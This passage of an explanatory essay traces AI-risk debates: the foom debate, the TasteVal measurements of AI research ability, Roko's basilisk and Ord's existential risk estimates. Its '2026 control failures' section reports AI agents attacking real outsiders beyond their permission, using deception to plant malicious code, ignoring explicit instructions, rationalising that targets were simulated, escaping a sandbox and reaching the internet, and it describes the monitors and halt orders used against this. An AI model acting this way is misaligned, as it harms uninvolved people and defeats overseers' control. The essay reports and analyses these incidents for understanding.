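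$$I = \left(1 + \tfrac{t}{2}\right)^{2} \;(p = 0.5), \qquad I = e^{t} \;(p = 1), \qquad I = \frac{1}{1-t} \;(p = 2).$$

At $t = 0.9$, ability is about 2.1 for $p = 0.5$, 2.5 for $p = 1$ and 10 for $p = 2$. At $t = 1$, ability for $p = 2$ becomes infinite. Nothing physical can become infinite, so something the equation leaves out, such as the supply of chips or electricity, would have to slow the growth before then. The difference between the three cases is clearer in the times between doublings.

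| Exponent | Time to the first doubling | To the second | To the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p = 0.5$ | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.66 |
| $p = 1$ | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| $p = 2$ | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The dispute about speed therefore depends on $p$, especially on whether it is above 1. Early data are a poor guide to $p$. At $t = 0.5$ the three abilities are 1.6, 1.6 and 2.0, and anyone who did not already know $k$ could easily mistake one curve for another. Ability also has no agreed unit, so growth may look steady on one scale and accelerating on another.

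### Hanson's objection

The 2008 debate on Overcoming Bias was mainly about how fast an AI could improve itself. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson and Yudkowsky used "foom" to mean an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

Hanson began by imagining a company, UberTool, that wants money to develop a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to suddenly dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. He wrote that tools do improve one another, but that these spurts of improvement usually run out, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

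Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. By 1962 Engelbart saw that computers could help make better computer tools, and he led a skilled team that spent years doing this. In 1968 the team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped the team much, because good tools also need "thousands of small insights", which come from a large community of builders and users. Engelbart's team never came close to taking over the world, and Hanson asked why anyone should expect a small team of AI minds to do so.

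This is an argument from the *outside view*, which means judging a case by the record of similar cases. In a magazine article that year, Hanson had pointed out that growth sped up enormously when farming replaced hunting and again when industry replaced farming, and that another such jump would cut the world economy's doubling time to between a week and a month. He expected the gains to be spread widely, though, with no single project far ahead. He listed conditions that widen or narrow the gap between the best competitor and the rest. The gap narrows when information leaks and rivals can copy it, when competitors share standards, and when they need to buy from one another. The first living things on Earth seem to have wiped out every alternative, but the first farmers and industrialists did not. Hanson attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily in the later cases.

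Yudkowsky agreed with most of the list and added what he called *recursivity*, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. He thought recursivity explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart, the inventor of the mouse, did not. The mouse saved Engelbart some time, but he went on thinking with the same brain, whereas an AI that improved its own design would use the improved version to make the next improvement. Yudkowsky also thought farming was too modest a comparison and preferred the arrival of animal and human brains. He argued that past economic growth is a poor guide to a process with a different cause. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood recursivity and did not see why AIs would build up more of an advantage than human teams with tools.

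Later in the debate Yudkowsky argued that once a system's output feeds back into itself, the process should either fizzle out or explode, and that only a narrow range of diminishing returns would give steady growth. The equation does not support this, because although exactly exponential growth requires $p = 1$, every value from 0 up to 1 gives growth that continues forever without exploding. His biological evidence was better. Human brains are only a few times larger than those of chimpanzees and are organized in much the same way, yet people build cities and chimpanzees do not, so returns to better brains do not seem to have diminished much between the two. But this is a single case in which evolution made the improvements, so it does not determine $p$ for a machine that redesigns itself.

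Hanson's view of who would benefit has held up better than Yudkowsky's. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected a small private team to build advanced AI, but progress since 2008 has needed vast computing power and many shared techniques, and several companies now have leading models. Hanson also thought that machine intelligence was more likely to come from computer copies of human brains, which nobody has made. Whether AI would recursively improve itself remained an open question while AI contributed little to AI research, but its contribution is no longer small.

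### Can AI improve AI?

The most direct recent measurement, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), tests how well AI models choose experiments. It gave 20 models eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting the text on which to train a small language model. Each model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate, fixed AI wrote the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on one specialised chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, at least two to a problem, and the best human attempt on each problem became the standard for comparison.

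Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95 per cent interval: 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. An attempt cost about $282, against $9,123 for a human expert. The efficiency of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. The equation gives shrinking doubling times when $p$ is above 1.

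They are not enough to show that it is. The quality of the models' final results, ignoring how long they took, has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no sign of acceleration. Two reasonable measures of the same runs therefore lead to different conclusions about $p$. None of the models improved itself, either. People chose the problems, and people at AI companies built each new model with growing budgets and some help from AI. The sudden change of pace in December 2025 could have come from a new training method as easily as from feedback.

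Jaffe and Sherburn also sorted 540 of the models' submissions by originality and found no component that was new to the literature. A search of about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs found none either. This is a real limit if runaway improvement needs new ideas, but the human experts' submissions had no new components either. The experts were better than the models at judging whether a result meant anything. The best of them measured how much scores varied by chance and ignored smaller gains, which one of the strongest models rarely did. In real research, the scoring rule is usually hidden. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid it on four problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by half or more, although with so few problems the drop could be chance.

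TasteVal doesn't cover the choice of what to work on, where models seem weaker. In an Anthropic test with 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, human researchers chose the proposal that experts preferred about 77 per cent of the time. The best model did so about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Hall and Myers (2026) found a similar result in political science in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, where the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions.

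Economists have a more careful version of the question about $p$. Tom Cunningham and colleagues, whose model Jaffe and Sherburn use, measure ability in points on an index that combines many benchmarks. They calculate that AI could keep algorithmic progress going by itself only if each extra point raised effective research effort by more than about 15 per cent. From the speed-ups that companies report, they put the actual effect at about 9 per cent, which is too low. They did not count better choice of experiments. On TasteVal's recent trend, efficiency doubles every 4.6 points, which adds

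$$\frac{\ln 2}{4.6} \approx 0.151,$$

or about another 15 per cent a point, for the part of research spending that goes on experiments. That is enough to pass the threshold over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible, provided that AI runs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of the money still goes to human researchers, the process sustains itself only under the more favourable assumptions, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30 per cent of spending.

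These calculations assume that a trend from small problems on one chip holds for the largest projects, and Jaffe and Sherburn call them "naive extrapolations, not forecasts". Even so, Hanson's comparison with Engelbart is weaker than it was, because Engelbart's tools never chose his next experiment. The evidence now makes a self-sustaining loop a serious possibility but doesn't show that one has begun.

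### Failures of control in 2026

Self-improvement would be safe if people could rely on AI to stay within the limits they set. On 28 July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that the institute had run one cybersecurity exercise 122 times with several models, and that in ten runs an AI agent had acted without permission against real people and organisations on the internet. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of finding it.

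Nine of the ten runs involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the testers had deliberately given it internet access, and that it ran without the misuse protections Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In the worst case, the model used deception to try to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm.

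The institute then tried to find out why, using simulations without internet access. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary of earlier work that the model had been continuing from and added as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider. With about four, Mythos 5 usually said, when they asked it directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it resumed the task with all 16, it attacked in every sample. When explicitly told not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. The model often gave unsound reasons for saying that its target was simulated, and every reason the investigators classed as clearly invalid favoured carrying on.

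This counts against the hope of 2001 that an AI which fully understood human judgements might need no further safeguards. Mythos 5 could give the right judgement and then act against it. Järviniemi and colleagues think it was probably determined to complete its task, though they had no access to its training and call their evidence indirect. If they are right, the incident is a small example of a harmful means to a harmless end, which is what the step about power predicts. The incident did not involve seeking lasting power, resisting shutdown or self-improvement. All the tests involved cybersecurity exercises, where the aim is to break into systems, so they may be weak evidence about other work.

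In 100 further simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that attacks at first became more common as models became more capable. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 8 per cent of runs and Mythos 5 in 60 per cent. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. When Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 held back, they mainly cited practical obstacles, which a more capable model might overcome. The rate then fell sharply in the Anthropic models released after Mythos 5, to 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5, the best experimenter on TasteVal. Better training may explain the fall, which would fit the claim that goals and ability can vary separately. But the newer Anthropic models also suspected more often that their alignment was being tested, and the investigators could not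 tell how much of the improvement was due to that. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also uncertain, because in 89 per cent of runs it concluded that the results it was getting were fabricated.

OpenAI had failures of its own. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* covered another pause in September, the second in three months. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that this pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and that a research model had gained limited internet access. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), under the new rules training takes place offline, work stops automatically if monitors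 detect that a model has reached the internet, and a halt order cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds.

So far, people have had second attempts. AISI and OpenAI both found a failure, stopped it and changed their procedures, as engineers do after a bridge collapses. Yudkowsky's claim was about an AI that could prevent such corrections, and neither case involved one. The mind he imagined in his chapter, which thinks a million times faster than a person, would have the equivalent of 13 months to prepare in those 35 seconds. No model is known to be anything like that. A more immediate weakness of the halt order is that a person or monitor must first notice the problem. AISI learned of its incident from unusual data transfers, after the agents had acted.

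## Roko's basilisk (2010): a thought experiment about punishment by a future AI

By 2008 Yudkowsky had developed an argument about the danger of AI whose makers get its goals wrong. On 23 July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that even a superintelligence with the benevolent goals its makers intended might punish people who had known how much its creation mattered and had not given everything they could to the cause. Readers came to call the idea *Roko's basilisk*, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because learning of the threat would supposedly expose a person to it.

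### The argument of the post

Roko was an intern at the Singularity Institute at the time, according to *Roko's basilisk*, an article on RationalWiki, whose editors are hostile to the movement. A day earlier, Roko had written about the strain of giving to such a cause and about donors whose partners threatened to leave them over the money. In the new post, Roko proposed a way to relieve that strain and described the punishing AI as one more pressure on donors.

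The thought experiment concerned the kind of AI Yudkowsky had proposed, which would act on humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Such an AI would want to exist as soon as possible. About 150,000 people die every day, so around 55 million people it might have saved would die during a year's delay. An earlier catastrophe could also prevent it from existing at all. Donations to reduce existential risk would make the good outcome more likely. If people in 2010 could foresee that the AI would punish those who knew this and kept their money, some of them would give more. An AI that simply added up harms and benefits might therefore adopt a policy of punishment, since the suffering it caused would be small compared with the number of lives at stake. It would spare people who had never heard of the problem, because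 a threat cannot influence someone who does not know about it.

In a passage reproduced in the Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk*, Roko wrote that the AI "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors" who knew about existential risks but gave less than all their disposable income. Roko called this unjust but "oh-so-very utilitarian", and proposed escaping it by buying a lottery ticket and firmly resolving to donate any winnings. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality, so some version of the donor would win and donate. When a reader asked whether Roko was really doing all this, Roko answered "sure".

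Donors who died before the AI arrived would escape punishment unless it could punish simulations of them. That threat matters only to people who think, as Yudkowsky does, that an accurate copy of a person is that person. *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (2026), a hostile post on the statistics blog West Coast Stat Views, asks why anyone should be terrified that a character based on them might suffer inside a computer. The question is fair, but it does not apply to people who expect to be alive when the AI arrives.

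Roko proposed changing the AI's design so that it could not punish people who were trying to reduce existential risk. Critics often describe the post as an appeal for donations, but Rob Bensinger, who worked for MIRI, pointed out in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015) that Roko wanted the opposite. When a commenter objected that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates, Roko replied, "I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks."

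### How a threat could work backwards in time

By the time the AI exists, the donors of 2010 have either given or not, and nothing it does can change that. Under *causal decision theory*, the standard account among philosophers, an agent should choose the act with the best effects. An AI that followed this theory would not punish the donors, so Roko's argument needs a different one.

Newcomb's problem shows why some people want an alternative to causal decision theory. A player can take either a closed box alone or both it and an open box that holds $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the player to take both. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the choice can't change what is already in the closed box. But if the predictor is right with probability $r$, players who take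 only the closed box receive $1{,}000{,}000\,r$ dollars on average, and players who take both receive $1{,}000{,}000\,(1-r) + 1{,}000$. Taking only the closed box yields more on average whenever $r$ is above 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly better than a coin toss.

Under Yudkowsky's *timeless decision theory*, the player should take only the closed box. The predictor works out the choice by following the player's reasoning, so the choice and the prediction match even though neither causes the other. An agent should therefore choose as if it were deciding the result of that reasoning everywhere it occurs, including in someone else's accurate prediction.

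Roko applied the same idea to a later agent influencing an earlier one. The Alignment Forum entry calls them Bob and Alice. Alice lives first, but she has Bob's program and can see from it that he will do things she likes if she leaves him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she does not. When Bob decides whether to carry out the threat, he treats his decision as determining what Alice foresaw. Nothing travels back in time, and the effect depends entirely on Alice predicting Bob accurately. A human therefore has to predict a superintelligence, which reverses the roles in Newcomb's problem, where a powerful predictor predicts a human.

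### Whether the threat would work

Let $B$ be what the AI gains if a donor gives in, and $C$ the cost to it of carrying out a punishment. Let $p$ be the chance that the donor gives in if the AI really would punish, and $q$ the chance if it would not. A policy of punishing is worth $pB - (1-p)C$ and a policy of not punishing is worth $qB$, so punishing is better only when

$$(p - q)\,B > (1 - p)\,C.$$

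The usual objection on LessWrong was that punishing after the fact wastes resources. This objection is decisive for a causal agent, which considers only the resources spent, $C$. A timeless agent compares whole policies, so whether punishment is worthwhile depends on $p - q$, how much a real threat changes what donors do.

Yudkowsky argued on Reddit in 2014 that nobody could make that difference large enough. An AI would prefer to have people believe in the punishment without having to inflict it. Someone who cannot tell an AI that would punish from one that is bluffing will treat both the same way, so $p$ equals $q$ and the AI gains nothing by carrying out the punishment. Yudkowsky thought that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to be blackmailed this way, even if they tried to be.

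This is a strong objection, but it works only if $p - q$ is very small. If $C$ were a millionth of what the AI stood to gain, a difference of one in a million would be enough to justify punishing. The threat is much less plausible for two other reasons. A benevolent AI would have to count the torture as part of $C$, and Yudkowsky denied that an AI willing to torture people could be called friendly. The difference could also be negative, because people who believe that an AI will torture them have a reason to stop anyone from building it, which is how Roko reacted.

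Donors can also make $p$ equal to $q$ deliberately, by refusing no matter what happens. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which develops a successor to the timeless theory, gives the example of a blackmailer who will send a woman called Fiona a letter demanding $1,000 only if she is predicted to pay. Fiona would refuse even with the letter in her hand, because people who refuse do not get such letters. A perfect predictor would therefore never send her one. A fallible predictor occasionally will, and she will suffer for refusing, though refusing may still be the best policy available.

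Refusal also has to start early enough. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes "retro blackmail", in which the blackmailer judges an agent by its original program, so a later promise to refuse helps only if the blackmailer could have predicted it from that program. A reader who is frightened by the basilisk and then decides to ignore it is therefore not too late, provided that the AI predicts the decision as well as the fear.

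Yudkowsky has since suggested, in a discussion of commitments in general, that an agent need not refuse every time. Suppose two people must agree on how to split $10 or get nothing, and one insists on $6 where $5 would be fair. The other can agree with a probability slightly below 5/6, so that demanding $6 earns slightly less than $5 on average. According to the Alignment Forum entry, nobody had proved which of these theories resist blackmail in general. People could therefore still worry that someone might repair Roko's argument.

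Another reply adapts the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because they would give up little for a possible infinite reward, and critics answered that a different god might punish that belief. Similarly, a rival AI might punish people for helping the first one. Let $a$ be the chance of punishment for not helping, $b$ the chance of punishment for helping, $L$ the harm of being punished and $g$ the cost of giving. Giving is then worthwhile only if $(a - b)L > g$. The objection does not show that $a$ and $b$ are equal, and if $L$ is enormous, even a tiny difference between them would matter. One worried LessWrong user argued that the original basilisk must be more likely than its rivals because more people have thought of it. But an idea's fame in 2010 is very weak evidence about which AI people will build, so nobody has good grounds for saying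 whether $a$ or $b$ is larger. This reply is weaker than the point about $p - q$, which applies to the rivals too.

### The deletion and the ban

Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot and wrote, partly in capitals, that people must not think about distant blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive. He recommended that people accept mutually beneficial bargains of this kind and "ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail". Within four hours he had deleted the post and the comments, and he banned the subject from the site. The ban lasted about five years.

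In 2014 Yudkowsky said that he had never thought Roko's version was right, but had feared that some unknown variant might work. He reasoned that an idea that could only harm its readers did not belong on the site, however improbable the harm. His 2010 comment partly supports this account, since he doubted even then that anyone knew enough to be in danger. But he also wrote that Roko had potentially given superintelligences "an increased motive to do extremely evil things", so readers had some reason to think he took the threat seriously. He later called the deletion a huge mistake.

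One user protested by threatening to email right-wing bloggers each time a moderator censored a post, in the hope of provoking harmful regulation that would make a catastrophe slightly more likely. Yudkowsky did not give in, which is what his theory recommends.

The ban also left outsiders to explain the argument. In a 2016 survey of LessWrong readers, 323 people said they had first read it in Roko's post and 314 on RationalWiki. Bensinger blamed LessWrong's moderation for much of the resulting myth, because members could not describe their own views there.

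### How many people it frightened

There is little early evidence of distress. Roko reported that one person at the institute had had terrible nightmares. Yudkowsky wrote of "actual psychological damage to at least some readers" but gave no number. The magazine *Slate* later reported him as saying that several users had come close to breakdown. These reports all come from Roko and Yudkowsky, and the only sufferer they identify is Roko, who left the site, deleted his posts and wished he had never heard of the Singularity. He put the chance of serious harm to himself at about 1 in 500. Ziz LaSota, the central figure of a later group, the Zizians, also wrote of fearing endless torture by unfriendly AIs.

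Accounts differ on how the other readers reacted. *Roko's basilisk* describes commenters who believed that reading the post had put them in danger, while Bensinger says that commenters promptly rejected the argument. The 2016 survey is better evidence than either. Of 1,469 people who gave an opinion, 72 per cent thought the argument was wrong and 23 per cent thought it was correct but inapplicable for other reasons. Only 75 people, or 5 per cent, thought it was correct without qualification, and eight of them had said earlier that they did not know what the argument was.

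The survey also asked people the longest they had ever worried about the basilisk. Of the 1,518 who answered, 714 had never worried, 711 had worried for an hour at most, 80 for between a day and a week, and 13 for a month or more. When asked separately, only 21 per cent said they had ever felt anxious about it, so many apparently counted a passing thought as worry. People with anxiety disorders, especially obsessive-compulsive disorder, were more likely to have been anxious. The survey was anonymous and voluntary, and it came six years after the post, so it may have missed people who left the site because of the basilisk. The results still suggest that the idea hardly troubled most people but did lasting harm to a few.

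### The basilisk as a description of the movement

Far more people have used the basilisk to describe rationalists than have believed in it. In 2014 *Slate* called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time" and wrote that at least some LessWrong members accepted all its premises. In July 2026 the blog West Coast Stat Views was still writing about "True Believers" terrorised by the basilisk. The blogger quotes the software commentator Carl Brown, who concedes that some people worried about AI reject every version of the basilisk, but thinks it shows what powers they expect a superintelligence to have.

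RationalWiki's more careful criticism is that Yudkowsky and his site reject the basilisk while promoting almost all the ideas behind it. This is largely true, and Roko made the same point. But the basilisk also requires that someone today can predict a superintelligence well enough to be blackmailed by it, and a person can deny this while accepting timeless decision theory, friendly AI and simulated minds.

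The charge that MIRI profited has little support. Bensinger noted that the people who made the charge never cited anyone using the argument to raise money. In the survey, people who thought the argument correct were about twice as likely as others to have given to MIRI. But they gave only $6,601, about 5 per cent of all reported donations, and they made up about the same share of respondents with an opinion on the argument. People who worry about AI in general are probably more likely both to donate and to be troubled by the basilisk.

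### Singler's study of hope and despair

The anthropologist Beth Singler compared the basilisk with Pascal's wager in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*. In an ethnography published in 2019, she treated the LessWrong forum as a case of "existential despair" and a two-day transhumanist conference in Britain as a case of "existential hope". She attended the conference and joined in its discussions, but mainly read the forum without taking part.

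About 60 people came to the conference, most of them young white men studying philosophy or science. One speaker, whom Singler calls E, said there was a strong ethical duty to end unpleasant experience in all sentient beings, and that technology could make people happier from birth. When audience members brought up the drugged citizens of *Brave New World*, E replied that happier people would be more active and harder to dominate. Singler observed that these hopes grew out of dissatisfaction with human life as it is, and concluded that anxiety lay behind the hope as well as the despair.

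She attributes the despair to the anxiety people feel when they perceive a mind where they do not expect one. The basilisk is an extreme case, because the mind does not yet exist but already seems to make demands. This plausibly explains why the idea is unsettling, but she does not test it against simpler explanations, such as fear of torture.

Such a study can show in detail how people talk about the future, which images they share and what they urge one another to do. At the conference, Singler could also put her interpretations to the people she was studying, who strongly denied it when she suggested that their search for an ultimate moral truth sounded religious. Reading a forum doesn't let a researcher check what people meant or felt in this way. Two cases chosen as illustrations also cannot show how common hope or despair is in either group. The difference in setting could also affect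 each group's mood, since a society recruiting members at a conference has reason to sound hopeful.

The evidence for despair on LessWrong is especially narrow. It consists largely of Roko's argument and Yudkowsky's comment about psychological damage. Many of the frightened remarks Singler quotes come from Twitter users reacting to a robot video or a game of Go. She also says forum members can work towards creating the being that threatens them, whereas Roko wanted to prevent anyone from building it. In the 2016 survey, 94 per cent of respondents said they were not currently worried about the basilisk. Singler took her figures for members' age, sex and religion from that survey but did not use its answers about the basilisk.

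## The Precipice (2020): nuclear war, collapse and AI on one scale of probability

Few members of the movement worried about the basilisk for long. Those who gave money or chose careers to prevent a catastrophe mostly worried about nuclear war, pandemics or badly designed AI, and they wanted a way to compare these risks. They settled on the probability that a disaster would permanently destroy humanity's prospects. On that measure, AI usually ranks above nuclear war, even for some people who think a nuclear war is much more likely than an AI disaster.

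### From Parfit's three outcomes to Bostrom's rule

The moral argument comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the bigger difference between peace and the war with survivors, but he believed the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

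Parfit was counting what would come after the war as well as the deaths. Deaths alone would make his claim look wrong, because with 8 billion people alive, the war with survivors kills 7.92 billion and total extinction adds only 80 million. But civilisation is a few thousand years old and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion, so survivors who rebuilt could have nearly all of history ahead of them. If the population returned to 8 billion and people lived for 80 years, there would be 100 million births a year, or 100 trillion over a million years. The argument depends on the survivors rebuilding, because the two wars would be almost equally bad if 80 million scattered people were bound to die out.

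Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk includes the same idea, covering a drastic and permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. He divided such outcomes into four kinds. A *bang* is sudden extinction. In a *crunch*, people survive but never become posthuman. In a *shriek*, they become posthuman but achieve only a small part of what would have been desirable. In a *whimper*, a posthuman civilisation gradually loses everything people value. A nuclear war could be a bang, or a crunch if the survivors never rebuilt. Bostrom lists badly programmed superintelligence twice, because it might kill everyone or take over and impose its faulty goals.

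This breadth causes confusion. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies explains in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* that "terminal" in Bostrom's scheme includes outcomes that people survive. Many other writers use "existential risk" to mean extinction alone.

Bostrom's rule of thumb, *maxipok*, was to maximise the probability of an "okay" outcome, meaning one without an existential disaster. Under this rule, a war that kills 3 billion people counts as okay if humanity later recovers. Bostrom did not think such a war acceptable, and he allowed that people have other moral aims. He wanted the rule to stop people putting effort into projects that merely feel good.

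### Ord's table

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who helped start the effective altruism movement, estimated the chance that each of these dangers would destroy humanity's long-term potential within a hundred years.

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
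| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Exploding stars | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| All risks together | 1 in 6 |

Ord's estimates add up to about 19 per cent, or 18 per cent if the dangers are independent. Both figures are close to his total of one in six, given how heavily he rounded. AI makes up more than half of the sum. Ord includes nanotechnology, which came first on Bostrom's list and determined Yudkowsky's deadline in 2000, in the 1 in 50 for "other" risks, along with permanent dystopias, aliens and a few more.

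Ord explained how he reached the numbers to Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *#72*, of the podcast 80,000 Hours, which an effective altruist careers charity produces. For nuclear war he multiplied a 5 per cent chance of a full-scale war by a 2 per cent chance that such a war would end humanity's potential. For AI he multiplied a 50 per cent chance that people create something more intelligent than themselves this century by a 20 per cent chance that they then lose control of the future:

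$$0.05 \times 0.02 = 0.001 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1.$$

Ord lowered his nuclear estimate while writing the book. The main way a war might kill everyone is *nuclear winter*, in which smoke from burning cities darkens and cools the planet. But scientists now studying it said when asked that they did not see how it could cause extinction. New Zealand, for example, is an unlikely target and could go on fishing. His remaining worry was mostly about the unknown. Nuclear weapons had existed for 38 years before anyone suggested nuclear winter, so there may be other effects that nobody has noticed. A future arms race could also produce ten or a hundred times as many bombs.

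Ord's figure for creating superhuman AI matched surveys of experts and the public, but his 20 per cent chance of losing control was a judgement. He argued that human intelligence put people in charge of the planet, and that anyone much more than 80 per cent sure that people will stay in charge after building something more intelligent should explain why.

Ord's total of one in six already includes his hope that people will respond as the dangers become obvious. If people kept mostly ignoring them, he would put it at about one in three.

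Ord warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. Even if the nuclear figure were three times too low and the AI figure three times too high, AI would still be about eleven times riskier. Only much larger errors would reverse the order, and Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, suspected that the errors might be that large. Aird was also unsure whether "unaligned AI" included an AI that faithfully serves a tyrant, or one that upsets nuclear deterrence as a side effect of doing its job. Fodor (2020), in *Critical review of 'The Precipice'*, disputed the estimates for AI and pandemics, which make up most of the one-in-six total.

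### How the measure changes the ranking

An invented example shows why people who agree on every probability can still rank the dangers differently.

| | Nuclear war | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it happens | 10% | 1% |
| Deaths if it does | 3 billion | 8 billion |
| Chance of no recovery if it does | 1% | 100% |
| **Expected deaths** | **300 million** | **80 million** |
| **Existential risk** | **0.1%** | **1%** |

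Nuclear war is nearly four times worse in expected deaths, and AI is ten times worse as an existential risk. The two measures can be combined. Let $F$ be the value of humanity's lost future, in billions of present lives. The expected losses are then

$$0.3 + 0.001F \;\text{ for nuclear war} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.08 + 0.01F \;\text{ for AI},$$

and AI is worse when $F$ is more than about 24. At 100 million births a year, 24 billion people is about 240 years of births. So nobody has to care about trillions of descendants to put AI first in this example. It is enough to count everyone born in the next two and a half centuries as fully as people alive today.

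The result is much more sensitive to the chance of recovery. If 10 per cent of such wars led to permanent collapse instead of 1 per cent, nuclear war would have the same existential risk as AI and many more expected deaths. It would then be worse than AI regardless of how much value is placed on the future.

### Whether survivors would rebuild

Ord found that some people put humanity's chance of recovery at 99.9 per cent and others at 10 per cent, and he had little evidence to offer for either estimate.

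The historical record is mildly encouraging. Civilisation arose independently more than five times, so it would be odd if it had only a one-in-ten chance of arising again. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's people, yet civilisation did not collapse even there. The fall of Rome made little difference to China or the Americas. But industry has arisen only once, as Wiblin pointed out, and some historians think it depended on a lucky combination of technology and politics.

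The probability of collapse depends on how it is defined. Ord meant a world with no civilisation anywhere, as 15,000 years ago, and found it very hard to see how a nuclear war could cause that. He conceded that he might be considering the wrong level of collapse. A fall to the technology of 1500 is easier to recover from but also much more likely, so it could account for more of the danger.

Koehler asked whether survivors without technology would at least be safe from extinction. Humans have lasted about 2,000 centuries, which suggests that natural disasters have less than about a 1 in 2,000 chance per century of wiping them out. Ord roughly agreed, unless whatever caused the collapse had also damaged the planet. The same method gives little reassurance about civilisation. Cities and writing have existed for about 50 centuries, which limits the risk only to about 2 per cent a century, and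 industry has existed for two, which raises that limit to about 50 per cent.

Rationalists had argued about recovery long before. A LessWrong reader commenting on a 2011 fundraising appeal by the Singularity Institute put the chance of nuclear war preventing a good Singularity at 0.1 to 1 per cent. The reader thought that a crippled civilisation might never get that far, and that people in an unstable society would take fewer precautions with dangerous technology. Another commenter replied, unhappily, that a nuclear war would probably reduce existential risk overall, because people would have more time to think about it while they rebuilt, but added that trying to start one for that reason was "not a winning strategy". The two disagreed about whether survivors would be more careful than people today, and neither had evidence. In 2023 Yudkowsky would publicly accept some risk of nuclear war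 in order to stop AI.

### AI as a way out of nuclear danger

In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence to be developed early. He wrote that people would have to face its dangers "at some point no matter what", and that it could help with all the other dangers by giving advice on policy or speeding up work on defences. Some effective altruists still argue this way about nuclear war. They think that a war will come eventually if the yearly risk never falls, and that the return of hostility between the great powers shows that trade and diplomacy cannot be relied on to end the danger. They think an AI wiser than any government might be able to end it.

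They also point to the absence of visible aliens. An AI that killed its makers could go on to spread through the galaxy, so perhaps we see no aliens because most civilisations destroyed themselves before they could build such an AI. Another explanation, which Bostrom thought quite possible, is that intelligent life hardly ever evolves.

The usual reply is that an extra decade of work on alignment justifies an extra decade of nuclear risk. Ord's figures strongly support this. His 5 per cent chance of full-scale war in a century is about 0.5 per cent in a decade, and with a 2 per cent chance that such a war causes an existential catastrophe, the added existential risk is 0.01 per cent. Under maxipok, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI from 10 per cent to below 9.99 per cent. Even counting only deaths, and supposing that the war would kill 3 billion people, the delay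 has to lower the risk of extinction from AI by only about 0.2 percentage points. Bostrom's case for speed assumed that superintelligence would be equally dangerous whenever it came, and anyone who thinks that alignment research works should reject that assumption.

### The 2022 tournament

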